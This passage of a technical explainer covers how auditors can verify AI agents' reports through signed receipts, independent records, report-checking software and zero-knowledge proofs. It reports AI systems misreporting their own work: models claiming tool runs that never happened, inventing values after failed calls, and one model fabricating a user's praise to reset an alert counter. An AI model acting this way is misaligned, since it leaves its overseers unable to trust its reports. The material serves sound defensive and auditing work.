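Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures cannot close this gap. For example, a vendor might claim that a manager approved every refund the agent paid in March, and give an auditor a signed and chained log of 40 approved refunds. Those may be all the refunds, or the agent may also have paid an unapproved one that the vendor left out. The auditor reads the same log in both cases and must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, so a careful auditor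 can never confirm the claim from the vendor's records alone. The proof holds even though Zhao assumes that the vendor may omit actions but never invents them.

One refund in the bank's records is enough to refute the claim, if the records show that the agent paid it and a complete, independent list of approvals has no entry for it.

Comparing the log with an outside record may show only that something is wrong. In a teaching example that Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log verifies and lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. To tell which happened, the auditor needs a further record, such as the identity of the program that sent the email.

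In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a second record helps. They examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. They then added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made it falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger kept outside the runtime, which logged what passed between the runtime and the model, exposed the falsehood every time.

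Gaps also appeared when nobody had tampered with the software. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the coding agent SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. This and a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs. A gap alone does not show that anyone meant to hide something.

In a further test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparing the two records before any of the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When the agent ran a program, the outside ledger logged whether the program reported success, but not its full output.

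The company's best protection is therefore a record from someone the vendor doesn't control, such as the bank's list of payments or the hosting firm's list of queries. The company should check that every payment has a receipt and every receipt has a payment, since a missing receipt suggests an omission and a missing payment suggests a fabrication. A proxy's log can serve as this second record only if the company or an outsider runs the proxy and every call passes through it. Maxwell notes that an agent with a shell or a built-in web tool could bypass the proxy.

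The company can also refuse any answer that arrives without a receipt. If the runtime fills in 4,120 from an old spreadsheet and never sends the query, it has no receipt from the hosting firm to show. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* describes a test of such a rule for messages between organisations. The checking software accepted 100 cases with a missing receipt, all under a setting that made receipts optional. The rule only helps with calls that the agent reports, so it would miss a refund that the agent pays and never mentions.

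### Logs that withhold receipts and services that collude

Even if the hosting firm publishes every receipt, the company may not find them all. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that a search returned every matching receipt. If 20 receipts carry the token's hash and the log returns only 10, those 10 still pass every check. The log's operator may have withheld the rest, the search index may be incomplete, or the firm may have published them in a different log.

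Figuera proposes three remedies, none of which the first version of Sello includes. The first is for the log to return a signed statement that its answer contains every matching entry at a given tree size. The signature doesn't make the statement true, but it lets the company prove the answer was false if another receipt turns up later. The second is for the company to download the whole log and search it locally, using a countersigned root to check that it has every entry. Ten million Sello envelopes would take up about 4.7 gigabytes, which is manageable for a company but inconvenient for one refund query. The third is for services to submit each receipt to several independent logs, so that all the operators would have to collude to hide it.

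Rekor v2 has made the second remedy more relevant. Sigstore removed the search index, which it had offered only on a best-effort basis, and planned a separate index whose results users could verify. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the new log has built-in witnessing, starts a fresh section each year and stores entries as static files that are efficient to read in bulk. An owner who wants one year's receipts could therefore scan that year's section. But Rekor v2 dropped the entry type for COSE, the signature format of Sello's envelopes, so Sello would need changes to use it.

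None of these remedies exposes a service that colludes with the agent's operator. The hosting firm could help the vendor by signing a false total or publishing no receipt. Sello relies on receipts from other services to expose this. For example, a real refund would normally also involve a bank, so a refund receipt without a matching bank receipt would be suspicious. Figuera calls this an additional defence, not a cryptographic guarantee, and it doesn't work for a database query that involves no other service.

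A service can also re-sign an old event to make it look like a second one. Sello counts receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, action type, hashes and time to the second, so two genuine, identical queries in the same second would count as one.

Figuera sketches a heartbeat system for agents that bypass participating services. Certain services would issue a receipt every few seconds during a session, whether or not the agent called them, and a missing heartbeat would suggest that someone was suppressing receipts. Nobody has built this for Sello, and the operator might be able to block the heartbeats. An agent could also keep the heartbeats running while it used a service that issues no receipts.

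### Adoption

According to Figuera, no service had adopted Sello as of mid-2026 because services faced no regulatory, commercial or customer pressure to issue receipts. The hosting firm would bear the computing cost and create evidence that others could use against it, while the company would get most of the benefit.

Software for signing on the tool's side has since become easier to find. Sello now has a Python kit that lets a developer add receipts to a tool with one line above the function, though its example is a mock calendar. Vouched's *Audit trails* describes an open-source library that signs every response from a Model Context Protocol server and now belongs to an industry foundation. Neither is evidence that many services want to issue receipts.

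Payments may offer a stronger incentive. The x402 protocol lets software pay for individual web requests, and its *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension in which the paid service signs a receipt after each successful payment. The receipt contains the web address, the payer, the payment network, the time and an optional payment reference, but no hash of the request or the response. If the hosting firm charged for refund queries this way, the company could prove that it had paid for an answer, but not whether the answer was 4,120 or 4,210.

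Figuera also hopes for a legal mandate, and points to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically. Zhao reports that these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, so an operator could comply with a log that it writes and signs itself.

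## Checking an agent's report against its receipts

A receipt exposes a misreported total only when someone compares the receipt with the agent's report. An auditor can do that by hand for a few disputed calls. For an agent that makes thousands of calls a day, the auditor needs software that finds the claims about tools in each reply and checks them against the receipts.

### How often models misreport their tool calls

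In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 often claimed to have run Python, even though it had no tool for running code. The model defended the claim when users questioned it, and in one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

Newer models fabricate tool use less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how earlier Claude models often wrote out tool calls and results as if a shell or database had run. When a prompt called for a capability the model lacked, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in 26.0% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 84.8%.

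Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives figures for how often a model's final report contradicted what it had done during training. On a shared set of tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier behind these figures flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also caught a case in which someone had asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count.

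Benchmarks built around tool use find more errors. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 1,000 tasks and distinguished three failures that an accuracy score combines: skipping a necessary tool, ignoring its result and fabricating its output. The best model used tools cleanly in 86.33% of cases.

The software around a model can also contribute to fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found fabrication rates between 0% and 42.5% across 13 models and traced many cases to this software. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the user received a result the model had predicted. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software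 and in 93.5% with the standard interface for tool calls.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied tool calls that take place but return nothing usable. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to query fictional company systems for exact values such as an account balance, and rigged every response to fail. On the 688 questions within the tools' described purpose, 14.1% of the model's replies were dishonest. Nearly all of these presented a value that the tool's response didn't support, and the rest gave a false reason for declining.

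Dishonesty depended most on whether the tool's response reported the failure. None of the replies was dishonest when the response had an error status, but 45.3% were when it had the status "ok" and the value was blacked out. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for handling a tool failure in any of them.

### How NabaOS checks a reply

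Basu's system, NabaOS, divides the work among the runtime, the model and a checking program. For the refund query, the runtime calls the tool and makes a receipt with a MAC. The receipt holds hashes of the input and output, a count of results, and a set of "facts", which are named values that tool-specific code extracts from the output. Here the facts might be `total: 4120`.

The runtime then gives the model the tool's raw output, the receipt's identifier and an instruction to label every factual claim with its source and the receipt that supports it. The model never sees the full receipt. Basu takes the labels from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the ways people come to know things. Each label calls for a different check:

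| Source of the claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | "Refunds in March came to 4,120." | Find the receipt, verify its MAC, compare count and facts |
| Inference | "Customers seem unhappy with the new model." | Confirm that the data it rests on appear in the receipts |
| Comparison | "March looks like last December." | Confirm that the comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "The trade press reports a recall." | Confirm that the agent fetched the source |
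| Absence | "There were no refunds in May." | Confirm that the tool returned no results |
| None | "Refunds will fall next quarter." | Flag as unverifiable |

The check on an inference is weak because it confirms that the evidence exists but not that the conclusion follows from it. Basu gives no procedure for deciding whether a comparison is valid. The user sees the reply with one of five trust levels, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded". A company can set the system to block replies that contradict a receipt, which would suit a trading agent better than a general assistant.

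NabaOS relies on the model to label its replies correctly. About 92% of Claude's replies included labels, as did 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from open-weight models. NabaOS treats a reply without labels as entirely ungrounded. A model could also label a guess as tool output, and the checker would then have to compare the sentence with the receipt using cruder methods.

Even with honest labels, a claim can cite the wrong receipt and still pass as verified. Suppose the agent writes that refunds in April came to 4,120 and cites the receipt for March. The checker compares the claim with facts from the tool's output, but the refund tool returned only a number. The month is in the query, which the receipt stores only as a hash. To catch the error, the checker needs the original query and must compare the months. An AER-1 receipt, which includes the arguments themselves, would make that comparison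 easier.

### What the benchmark measured

To test NabaOS, Basu built 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Each consists of a request, simulated tool outputs and a reply. In 1,200 scenarios, Basu altered a correct reply to introduce an error, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". The other 600 were clean. Basu reports that NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean replies and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. The best rival method, a small classifier that uses features of the reply, detected 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the clean replies.

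The six kinds of error occur equally often, 200 times each, so the detection rates translate directly into numbers of scenarios:

| Introduced error | Detection rate | Implied number out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 188.4 |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 182.6 |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 178.2 |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 175.2 |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 164.6 |
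| Invented source | 78.4% | 156.8 |

These figures do not support the headline rate. Because the six categories are the same size, the overall rate must be their average, 87.15%. Leaving out invented sources, the worst category, raises it only to 88.9%. Basu also gives rates by language, which average 90.8%, close to the headline rate. But the languages divide the same 1,200 scenarios into four equal groups, so the two averages should be equal, and they differ by the equivalent of more than 40 scenarios.

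None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of scenarios, either. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this, but Basu mentions no repeated runs. Results for the individual scenarios would show which figures are wrong, and until those are available, 87% is the safer number to quote.

NabaOS also missed 5.8% of invented tool calls, or about 12 scenarios. This is puzzling because Basu calls their detection deterministic: the runtime only has to look up the cited receipt in its complete list, which should never fail. The fault most likely lies in the step before the lookup, when the checker has to find the claim in the reply and work out which receipt it cites. If the checker overlooks the claim, it never does the lookup. The same step could explain why NabaOS missed about one in eight wrong counts, even though comparing two numbers is trivial. Basu attributes the slightly lower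 score in Chinese to misread Chinese numerals, which group digits by ten thousands, but doesn't explain the missed invented calls.

Invented sources are harder to check for because the checker has to fetch the cited page again, and the page may have changed or the site may refuse the request.

Even a 4% rate of false alarms can be a problem when errors are rare. Two thirds of the benchmark's replies contain an error, far more than a company would tolerate from a working agent. If only 1% of 10,000 replies were wrong, NabaOS at its headline rates would catch 91 of the 100 wrong ones and flag 396 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about four in five warnings would be false. Basu acknowledges that real errors may also be subtler than the artificial ones, such as a slightly misleading paraphrase of a tool's output.

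### What the signature contributes

In the receipt as Basu prints it, the MAC covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the result count or the extracted facts. Basu nevertheless writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Anyone able to edit the stored receipts could change `total: 4120` to `total: 4210` without invalidating the MAC. The checker would then approve a report that gave the false count of 4210 and flag one that gave thetrue count of 4120.

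The problem is easy to fix if the runtime keeps the raw output. Before each check, the runtime can hash that output, compare the result with the output hash that the MAC covers, and extract the count and facts again. New software could instead compute the MAC over the whole receipt.

But even a correct MAC would have made no difference to the benchmark. In NabaOS the runtime creates, stores and checks the receipts, while the model handles only their identifiers, so the model cannot alter the log whether or not the entries carry a MAC. An unsigned table of calls would expose an invented query or a wrong total just as well. None of the six kinds of error involves a forged or altered receipt, and Basu did not isolate the MAC's effect by running the same checker on an unsigned log. The gain over the rival methods comes from comparing the reply with a trustworthy record of the calls.

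The MAC becomes useful once receipts leave the runtime's control, for example when they are stored in a file that other programs can edit or on another company's server. So most of Basu's evidence that receipts suit interactive agents better than zero-knowledge proofs concerns comparing the agent's report with its receipts, and very little concerns cryptography.

### Checking claims of completed actions

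Epistemic Guard, Maxwell's proxy, includes a checker that reads the finished reply and needs no labels from the model. The checker focuses on the agent's claims about what it has done. For example, an agent might write, "I've emailed the March total to the finance director", when the mail server rejected the message.

The checker first sets aside text that asserts nothing, such as negations, conditionals and quotations. A small language model running on an ordinary processor then judges whether any remaining clause claims a completed action with an outside effect. If none does, the reply passes. Otherwise the checker verifies the signatures on the receipts from that turn and discards those for calls that failed or never ran. It searches the rest for a receipt that matches the claim's kind of action and its target, such as an email address or a file name. Here it would find none, so it would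 mark the sentence and prompt the agent to try again.

This design would not help the manager with the refund total. "Refunds in March came to 4,210" is not a claim about an outside effect, so it passes without a receipt. Even for claims about actions, the checker compares targets with the arguments of the calls, not with their results. NabaOS is better suited to catching wrong figures, and Epistemic Guard is better suited to catching false claims that an email was sent or a file was saved.

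Maxwell tested the checker on a fixed set of 250 replies, some from live chats and others written or paraphrased for the test. It caught 118 of 122 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 13 of the 128 other replies, for an accuracy of 93.2%. A second test used 60 live replies from agents whose calls went through the proxy, including some calls that the server rejected and some that crashed midway. The checker caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of 34 honest replies, and accuracy fell to 76.7%.

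The live test is the better guide to practice. Six of its 13 false alarms came from tools with names such as `execute_sql`, which the matching rules didn't recognise. A company's own refund tool could easily run into the same problem. The other seven came from sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed", so the checker penalised agents for admitting a failure. Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each causes only one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. That reasoning holds if the agent only rewrites its reply, but a false alarm does more harm if the agent responds by repeating the action, such as sending an email a second time.

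Maxwell had two larger language models judge the same live replies, and they scored 80.0% and 65.0%. With only 60 replies, neither score differs significantly from Epistemic Guard's. The larger models took about 70 milliseconds per reply on a graphics processor, while Epistemic Guard took 9 milliseconds without one.

Maxwell also ran the checker without receipts. Its accuracy on the live replies dropped from 76.7% to 58.3% because it could no longer tell true claims of success from false ones. This is better evidence for receipts than anything in Basu's benchmark, though it too measures the value of the record rather than the signature. The signature has a clearer purpose here than in NabaOS because the proxy writes the receipts to disk, and a separate program may read them later.

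### Failures that the tool does not report

Both checkers rely on what the tool returned. Sethi and colleagues found the most misreporting when a tool returned "ok" with no usable value. A receipt for such a call would record that the tool ran and succeeded. If the model then made up a balance, NabaOS could catch it because the number would not appear among the extracted facts. But if the tool returned a corrupted or outdated value and the model passed it on, the reply would match the receipt and could receive the highest trust level. Sethi and colleagues count such a reply as a fabrication when it includes no warning.

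They reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. With this change, 92 replies improved and one got worse. The model's declarations were accurate more than 99% of the time, so a runtime can search for the word FAILED and withhold the answer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that a failed call makes impossible, likewise found that a structured policy for reporting evidence was associated with far fewer unsupported claims.

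The model still writes the status line itself, so the runtime should also validate the tool's output against its schema. If the total reads "[REDACTED]", the runtime could then pass the model an explicit error, the kind of failure that Gemini reported honestly. An outdated total would still pass validation.

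## How a zero-knowledge proof shows that an output was computed correctly

Neither a signed receipt nor a report checker tests whether the tool's output is correct, so neither catches a refund tool that returns the wrong total, 4,210. An auditor could fetch the rows and add them again, but the company may not want to disclose its customers' refunds, and a large table takes time to process. With a computation proof, the hosting firm that runs the tool can show that its total is correct without the auditor seeing the rows or repeating the calculation.

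### The statement and its guarantees

Cryptographers call the hosting firm the prover. Its claim to the verifier, here the auditor, has this form:

> I know data w that match the commitment C, and the stated program, run on x and w, gives y.

Here x is the query alone ("total refunds in March"), w is the table of refunds and y is the total. The verifier knows the program, C, x and y, but not w.

The words "I know" are essential because proving only that a matching table exists would show nothing useful. Countless possible tables share each 256-bit hash, even though nobody can find two that do, and one of them almost certainly adds up to 4,210. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, defines knowledge through an imaginary algorithm called an extractor, which can run the prover, rewind it and run it again with different questions. If an extractor can recover w from any prover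 who convinces the verifier, that prover must have known w. This does not imply that the real verifier learns w, because it cannot rewind the prover.

A proof system needs two basic properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover with a correct output convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with a wrong output fails to convince the verifier, whatever strategy it uses, except with a small probability called the soundness error. Thaler's definition allows an error of up to one third because repeating the protocol reduces it, but practical systems aim for an extremely small error.

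Some systems are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Others, called arguments, are sound only against provers who cannot break the cryptography they use, such as a hash function. Almost every practical "proof" is an argument in this sense.

Zero-knowledge, an optional third property, means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. To show that a system has it, cryptographers describe a simulator, an efficient program that doesn't have w but produces transcripts that the verifier cannot tell from real ones. The verifier could then have learned from the simulator anything it could learn from the prover. A cheating prover can't use the simulator's method, because the simulator writes both sides of the conversation and can pick the verifier's questions first and fit the answers to them, whereas a real prover has to commit itself before it receives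 the next question.

### Committing to the table before the query

If the firm could choose C after hearing the query, it could change 500 to 590, commit to the altered table and prove that the rows add up to 4,210. The proof would be valid because the statement is true of the altered table.

The firm therefore has to fix C before it knows the query. For example, it could publish a commitment to the whole database in a transparency log every evening, and the auditor would accept only proofs that refer to the latest published C. To inflate the March figure, the firm would have to falsify a row before knowing which queries will come. The false row would also affect the annual total and that customer's statement, where someone might notice it.

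The commitment preserves any typing errors in the rows. It also omits later changes, so a proof given at noon leaves out a refund entered at eleven if the commitment was made before then. A firm that needs current answers has to publish a new commitment after each change.

### From a program to equations

Proof systems work on equations, so the program first has to be written as equations. The numbers in them belong to a finite field F. A simple example is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, where sums and products are taken modulo p and every number except 0 has a multiplicative inverse. The prime has to be larger than any total that can occur. With p = 4,099, 4,120 and 21 would be the same number. Thaler gives 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ as the usual range for the field's size.

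Suppose the table also contains refunds from other months, so the program has to select the March rows. Row i has a month mᵢ and an amount aᵢ. The prover adds a flag kᵢ, which should be 1 for March and 0 otherwise, a helper value eᵢ, and a running total tᵢ. Three equations per row are enough:

kᵢ = 1 − (mᵢ − 3) · eᵢ

(mᵢ − 3) · kᵢ = 0

tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + kᵢ · aᵢ

In a March row, mᵢ − 3 is zero, so the first equation gives kᵢ = 1. In any other row, the second equation gives kᵢ = 0, so the first holds only if eᵢ is the inverse of mᵢ − 3. The running total after each of the four March rows is 1,200, 2,150, 3,620 and 4,120, and an April row leaves it unchanged. One more equation sets the last running total equal to y.

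The helper value saves work because computing an inverse using only additions and multiplications takes a long chain of steps, while checking an inverse supplied by the prover takes a single multiplication. Thaler handles division the same way.

The prover runs the program, records all these values and commits to them. It must then show, without revealing the values, that thousands or millions of equations hold. The verifier picks a random weight for each equation. The prover multiplies the error in each equation (the left side minus the right) by that equation's weight and adds up the results. The sum is zero if every equation holds and almost certainly nonzero if any fails, so the prover can show that the program ran correctly by showing that this one sum is zero.

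Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, which can prove such sums. In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) argues that the fastest proof systems are fast because they use it. The refund total is itself a sum, so the protocol also applies to it directly.

### The sum-check protocol on four refunds

Label the four March rows with two bits:

f(0,0) = 1,200  f(0,1) = 950  f(1,0) = 1,470  f(1,1) = 500

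Exactly one polynomial has these values and contains no power of X or Y higher than the first:

f(X,Y) = 1,200 + 270X − 250Y − 720XY

The polynomial also has values at points where the table has no row, such as X = 3. Each of these values depends on every row, so changing one row changes the polynomial almost everywhere. A check at one random point can therefore expose an error in any row.

The firm claims that the four values add up to 4,120. In the first round, it adds over Y and leaves X open:

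g₁(X) = f(X,0) + f(X,1) = 2,150 − 180X

The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2,150 + 1,970 = 4,120. She then draws a random element of the field, called a challenge. If the challenge is 3, she computes g₁(3) = 1,610. This reduces the claim about four values to a claim about two, that f(3,0) + f(3,1) = 1,610.

In the second round, the firm sends

g₂(Y) = f(3,Y) = 2,010 − 2,410Y

The auditor checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 2,010 − 400 = 1,610, draws a second challenge, 5, and computes g₂(5) = −10,040. (In the field, a negative number −n is p − n.) It remains to compare this value with the committed table:

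f(3,5) = 8 · 1,200 − 10 · 950 − 12 · 1,470 + 15 · 500 = −10,040

The two values agree, so she accepts. Real challenges come from the whole field and have dozens of digits.

Suppose the firm falsely claims 4,210. Its first message has to add up to 4,210, so it can't send the correct line. It might send 2,195 − 180X, which gives 1,655 at X = 3 instead of the correct 1,610. Its second message then has to add up to 1,655. It could send 2,010 − 2,365Y, which passes the second check because 2,010 − 355 = 1,655. At Y = 5 this gives −9,815, but the table gives −10,040, so the auditor rejects the claim.

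The firm could still pass the check if it got a lucky challenge. Suppose it sends the line 2,204 − 198X, whose values at X = 0 and X = 1 also add up to 4,210. This line crosses the honest line at X = 3, so a challenge of 3 would replace the false claim with the true claim of 1,610, and the firm could answer honestly from then on. But two different lines cross at most once, so at most one of the |F| possible challenges can help the firm in the first round, and the same is true in the second. A claim of 4,210 therefore passes with probability at most 1/|F| + 1/|F| = 2/|F|, which is one in 2¹²⁷ for a field with 2¹²⁸ elements.

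For a polynomial with v variables and degree at most d in each, a false total goes undetected with probability at most vd/|F|. A table of a million rows needs only 20 variables, so the firm would send 40 field elements, or about 640 to 1,280 bytes, and the probability would be at most 20/|F|.

### Opening the commitment at a single point

The last step is still a problem because the auditor needs all the rows to compute f(3,5), and if she had them she could add them up herself. A Merkle root over the rows doesn't help much, because the firm would have to open every row to justify the value. The firm needs a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value at a single point without opening the rest.

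A simple version uses a mathematical group, a set whose elements can be multiplied together, with two public elements A and B. To commit to an amount a, the firm picks a secret random number s and publishes A^a · B^s. In a suitable group, nobody can feasibly open such a commitment to a different amount. When someone multiplies two commitments, the amounts inside them add up. The auditor can therefore take the firm's four commitments c₁ to c₄ and compute

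c₁⁸ · c₂⁻¹⁰ · c₃⁻¹² · c₄¹⁵

which is a commitment to f(3,5). The firm opens only this combined commitment and reveals −10,040. In this version the commitments take up as much space as the table. Thaler also describes schemes that compress the whole table into one short commitment and come with a short proof of the opened value. If the firm publishes that kind of commitment every evening, it can serve as C.

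The firm must also commit to the table before it sees the challenges. In the dishonest exchange above, the auditor's final check required f(3,5) to equal −9,815. A firm that had not yet committed could now change the last refund from 500 to 515. That row has weight 15, so f(3,5) would rise by 225 to −9,815 and the check would pass. The new table adds up to 4,135, so the auditor would accept a total of 4,210, which is wrong for both the original table and the new one.

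### Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash

The proof described so far requires the auditor to take part in a live exchange, and the transcript won't convince anyone else. A court cannot tell whether she drew the 3 at random or agreed on it with the firm beforehand. If they had agreed on it, the line 2,204 − 198X would have passed.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the live exchange. The prover computes each challenge itself, as a hash of what it has already fixed:

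r₁ = H(program, C, x, y, g₁)

r₂ = H(r₁, g₂)

According to zkSecurity, the technique first appeared in a signature scheme, and it works for any protocol in which the verifier's messages are public random values. The proof becomes a single file that the hosting firm can attach to its receipt and anyone can check years later.

The proof is secure only if the hash includes both g₁ and C. If r₁ were the hash of the round number alone, the firm could compute it in advance and pick a false line that crosses the honest one at that point. With g₁ in the hash, every change to the line produces a new, unpredictable challenge. Leaving out C would be just as bad, because the firm could compute the challenges first and then change a 500 to a 515. Thaler reports that several deployed systems have contained mistakes of this kind.

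Offline, the firm can also try one false line after another, without anyone noticing, until the hash lands on a crossing point. In a live exchange, an auditor would stop after a few failed proofs. A soundness error of 2⁻⁶⁰ might therefore be acceptable in a live exchange, but offline it lets the firm forge a proof with about 2⁶⁰ hashes. Thaler cites a 2020 estimate that almost 2⁶⁴ evaluations of SHA-1, an older hash function, would cost $45,000. The usual recommendation for proofs without interaction is that forgery should take at least 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps.

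The security argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash as a perfectly random function. No real hash function is perfectly random, so confidence that the argument applies to working software rests partly on experience.

### Hiding the rows

The protocol as described is not zero-knowledge. The auditor learns from the first message that the first two refunds add up to 2,150 and the last two to 1,970, and from the second that −2 · f(0,0) + 3 · f(1,0) = 2,010. This gives her three independent equations for the four refunds. If she is also a customer and knows that the refund of 1,200 was hers, she can work out the other three. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* presents a version of the protocol that hides these partial sums.

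According to that 2017 paper, such sums can be very hard to compute, so a verifier who receives them may gain a lot of extra knowledge.

One remedy is to add a random mask. Before the first round, the firm picks a random polynomial p(X,Y), commits to it and announces P, the sum of its values at the four points. The auditor replies with a random nonzero number ρ. The two then run the protocol on f + ρp, whose total should be 4,120 + ρP. For example, if p = 100 + 40X − 70Y and ρ = 2, then P is 340, the total is 4,800 and the first message is 2,410 − 20X instead of 2,150 − 180X. In practice the firm draws the coefficients of p from the whole field, so every line with the right total is equally likely to be the first message, whatever the refunds are.

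The firm can't use the mask to hide a false total. A false P would cancel the extra 90 in 4,210 only if ρ had one particular value, and the firm has to announce P before it learns ρ.

The opened value f(3,5) = −10,040 still reveals one equation about the refunds. To hide it, the firm can commit to f + cX(1 − X), where c is a random number. The added term is zero when X is 0 or 1, so the four rows and their total stay the same. At X = 3, the term shifts the opened value by −6c, which makes it random. The auditor must avoid 0 and 1 as challenges for X, and the messages become slightly longer.

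The answer can reveal private data even if the mask is perfect. If the company paid only one refund in March, the total for that month is the amount of that refund. Someone who gets the total for all customers and the total for all but one can subtract to find how much the remaining customer was refunded. The company therefore still has to decide which queries to allow.

### Purpose-built circuits and virtual machines

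A set of equations for one particular task, like the three for selecting March rows, is called a circuit. A specialist can keep the circuit small so that the proof takes less computation. But each new kind of query needs new equations, and if the specialist forgets one, false results may pass verification.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof system built for language models, with separate techniques for the operations inside them. Translating text generation directly into a circuit would either make the circuit grow with the square of the text's length or require a computation-heavy model of computer memory. DeepProve avoids both problems by certifying the finished output sequence.

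A zkVM is general-purpose. Its designers write equations for a simple processor once, and developers then compile ordinary programs for that processor. The prover runs the program and records a trace of the instruction and register contents at each step. The equations require each step to follow from the one before and every memory read to return the value last written to that address.

The trace keeps the proof manageable by listing only the values that change at each step. Each instruction changes few values, so the trace grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A naive circuit would copy the entire memory at every step, so a program with a million steps and a million memory cells would need about a trillion values.

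With a zkVM, the hosting firm could write its refund query in an ordinary programming language. The program would also have to hash the rows and compare the result with C, because otherwise the proof wouldn't show which table the query used. Proofs made this way take more computation, since one addition in the source code can become several processor steps, each with its own equations. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) lists Cairo, RISC Zero and Jolt as examples of zkVMs and calls their proofs "receipts" of correct execution. Unlike the signed receipts in the earlier sections, these are computation proofs and don't require trusting a signer.

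As Grigor and colleagues put it, either kind of proof covers a single computation of a fixed program. An agent chooses which tools to call as it works, so a proof for the refund query does not cover the rest of the agent's work.

### SNARKs and STARKs

Most available proof systems are called either SNARKs or STARKs. A SNARK is a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, where "succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check. A STARK is a scalable transparent argument of knowledge, where "transparent" means that the system needs no secret setup. A STARK made non-interactive with Fiat–Shamir also fits the definition of a SNARK, but people often use "SNARK" for systems based on elliptic curves, such as Groth16 and PLONK, and "STARK" for systems based on hashes.

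| | Groth16 | PLONK in its usual form | STARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Secret, new for each program | Secret, reusable up to a size limit | No secrets |
| Typical proof size | 100 to 200 bytes | Under 1 kilobyte | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Main assumption | Hard problems on elliptic curves | Hard problems on elliptic curves | A secure hash function |
| Large quantum computer | Could forge proofs | Could forge proofs | No known attack |

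In a secret setup, someone generates the system's public parameters from random numbers and then has to destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. To reduce this risk, several people can each contribute a part, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys theirs. *Choosing a SNARK*, a textbook chapter, describes how six people on three continents did this for the cryptocurrency Zcash. One worked inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and another took part from an aeroplane. They all destroyed their machines afterwards.

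Some systems combine the two approaches by producing a STARK and then using Groth16 to prove that the STARK is valid. The final proof is very short, but it relies on Groth16's secret setup and shares its weakness against quantum computers.

Proof size matters on a blockchain, where users pay for every byte. An auditor checking one refund total will hardly notice a 200-kilobyte file, and will probably care more about avoiding a secret setup that the hosting firm may have organised. If the proof must stay convincing for decades, resistance to quantum computers is another reason to prefer hash-based proofs.

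### Succinct proofs without zero-knowledge

The label "ZK" on a product does not guarantee secrecy. a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* criticizes the regular use of the term for proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge. Even "ZK-rollups", services that process blockchain transactions in bundles, typically use proofs without the zero-knowledge property.

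Many users don't need a zero-knowledge proof. If the company that owns the refund data can already see every row and only wants to know whether the hosting firm added them correctly, a succinct proof is enough. An outside auditor who must not see individual refunds needs a zero-knowledge proof. If the table has only four rows and no secrets, the auditor can add the numbers herself, so neither proof is worth the trouble.

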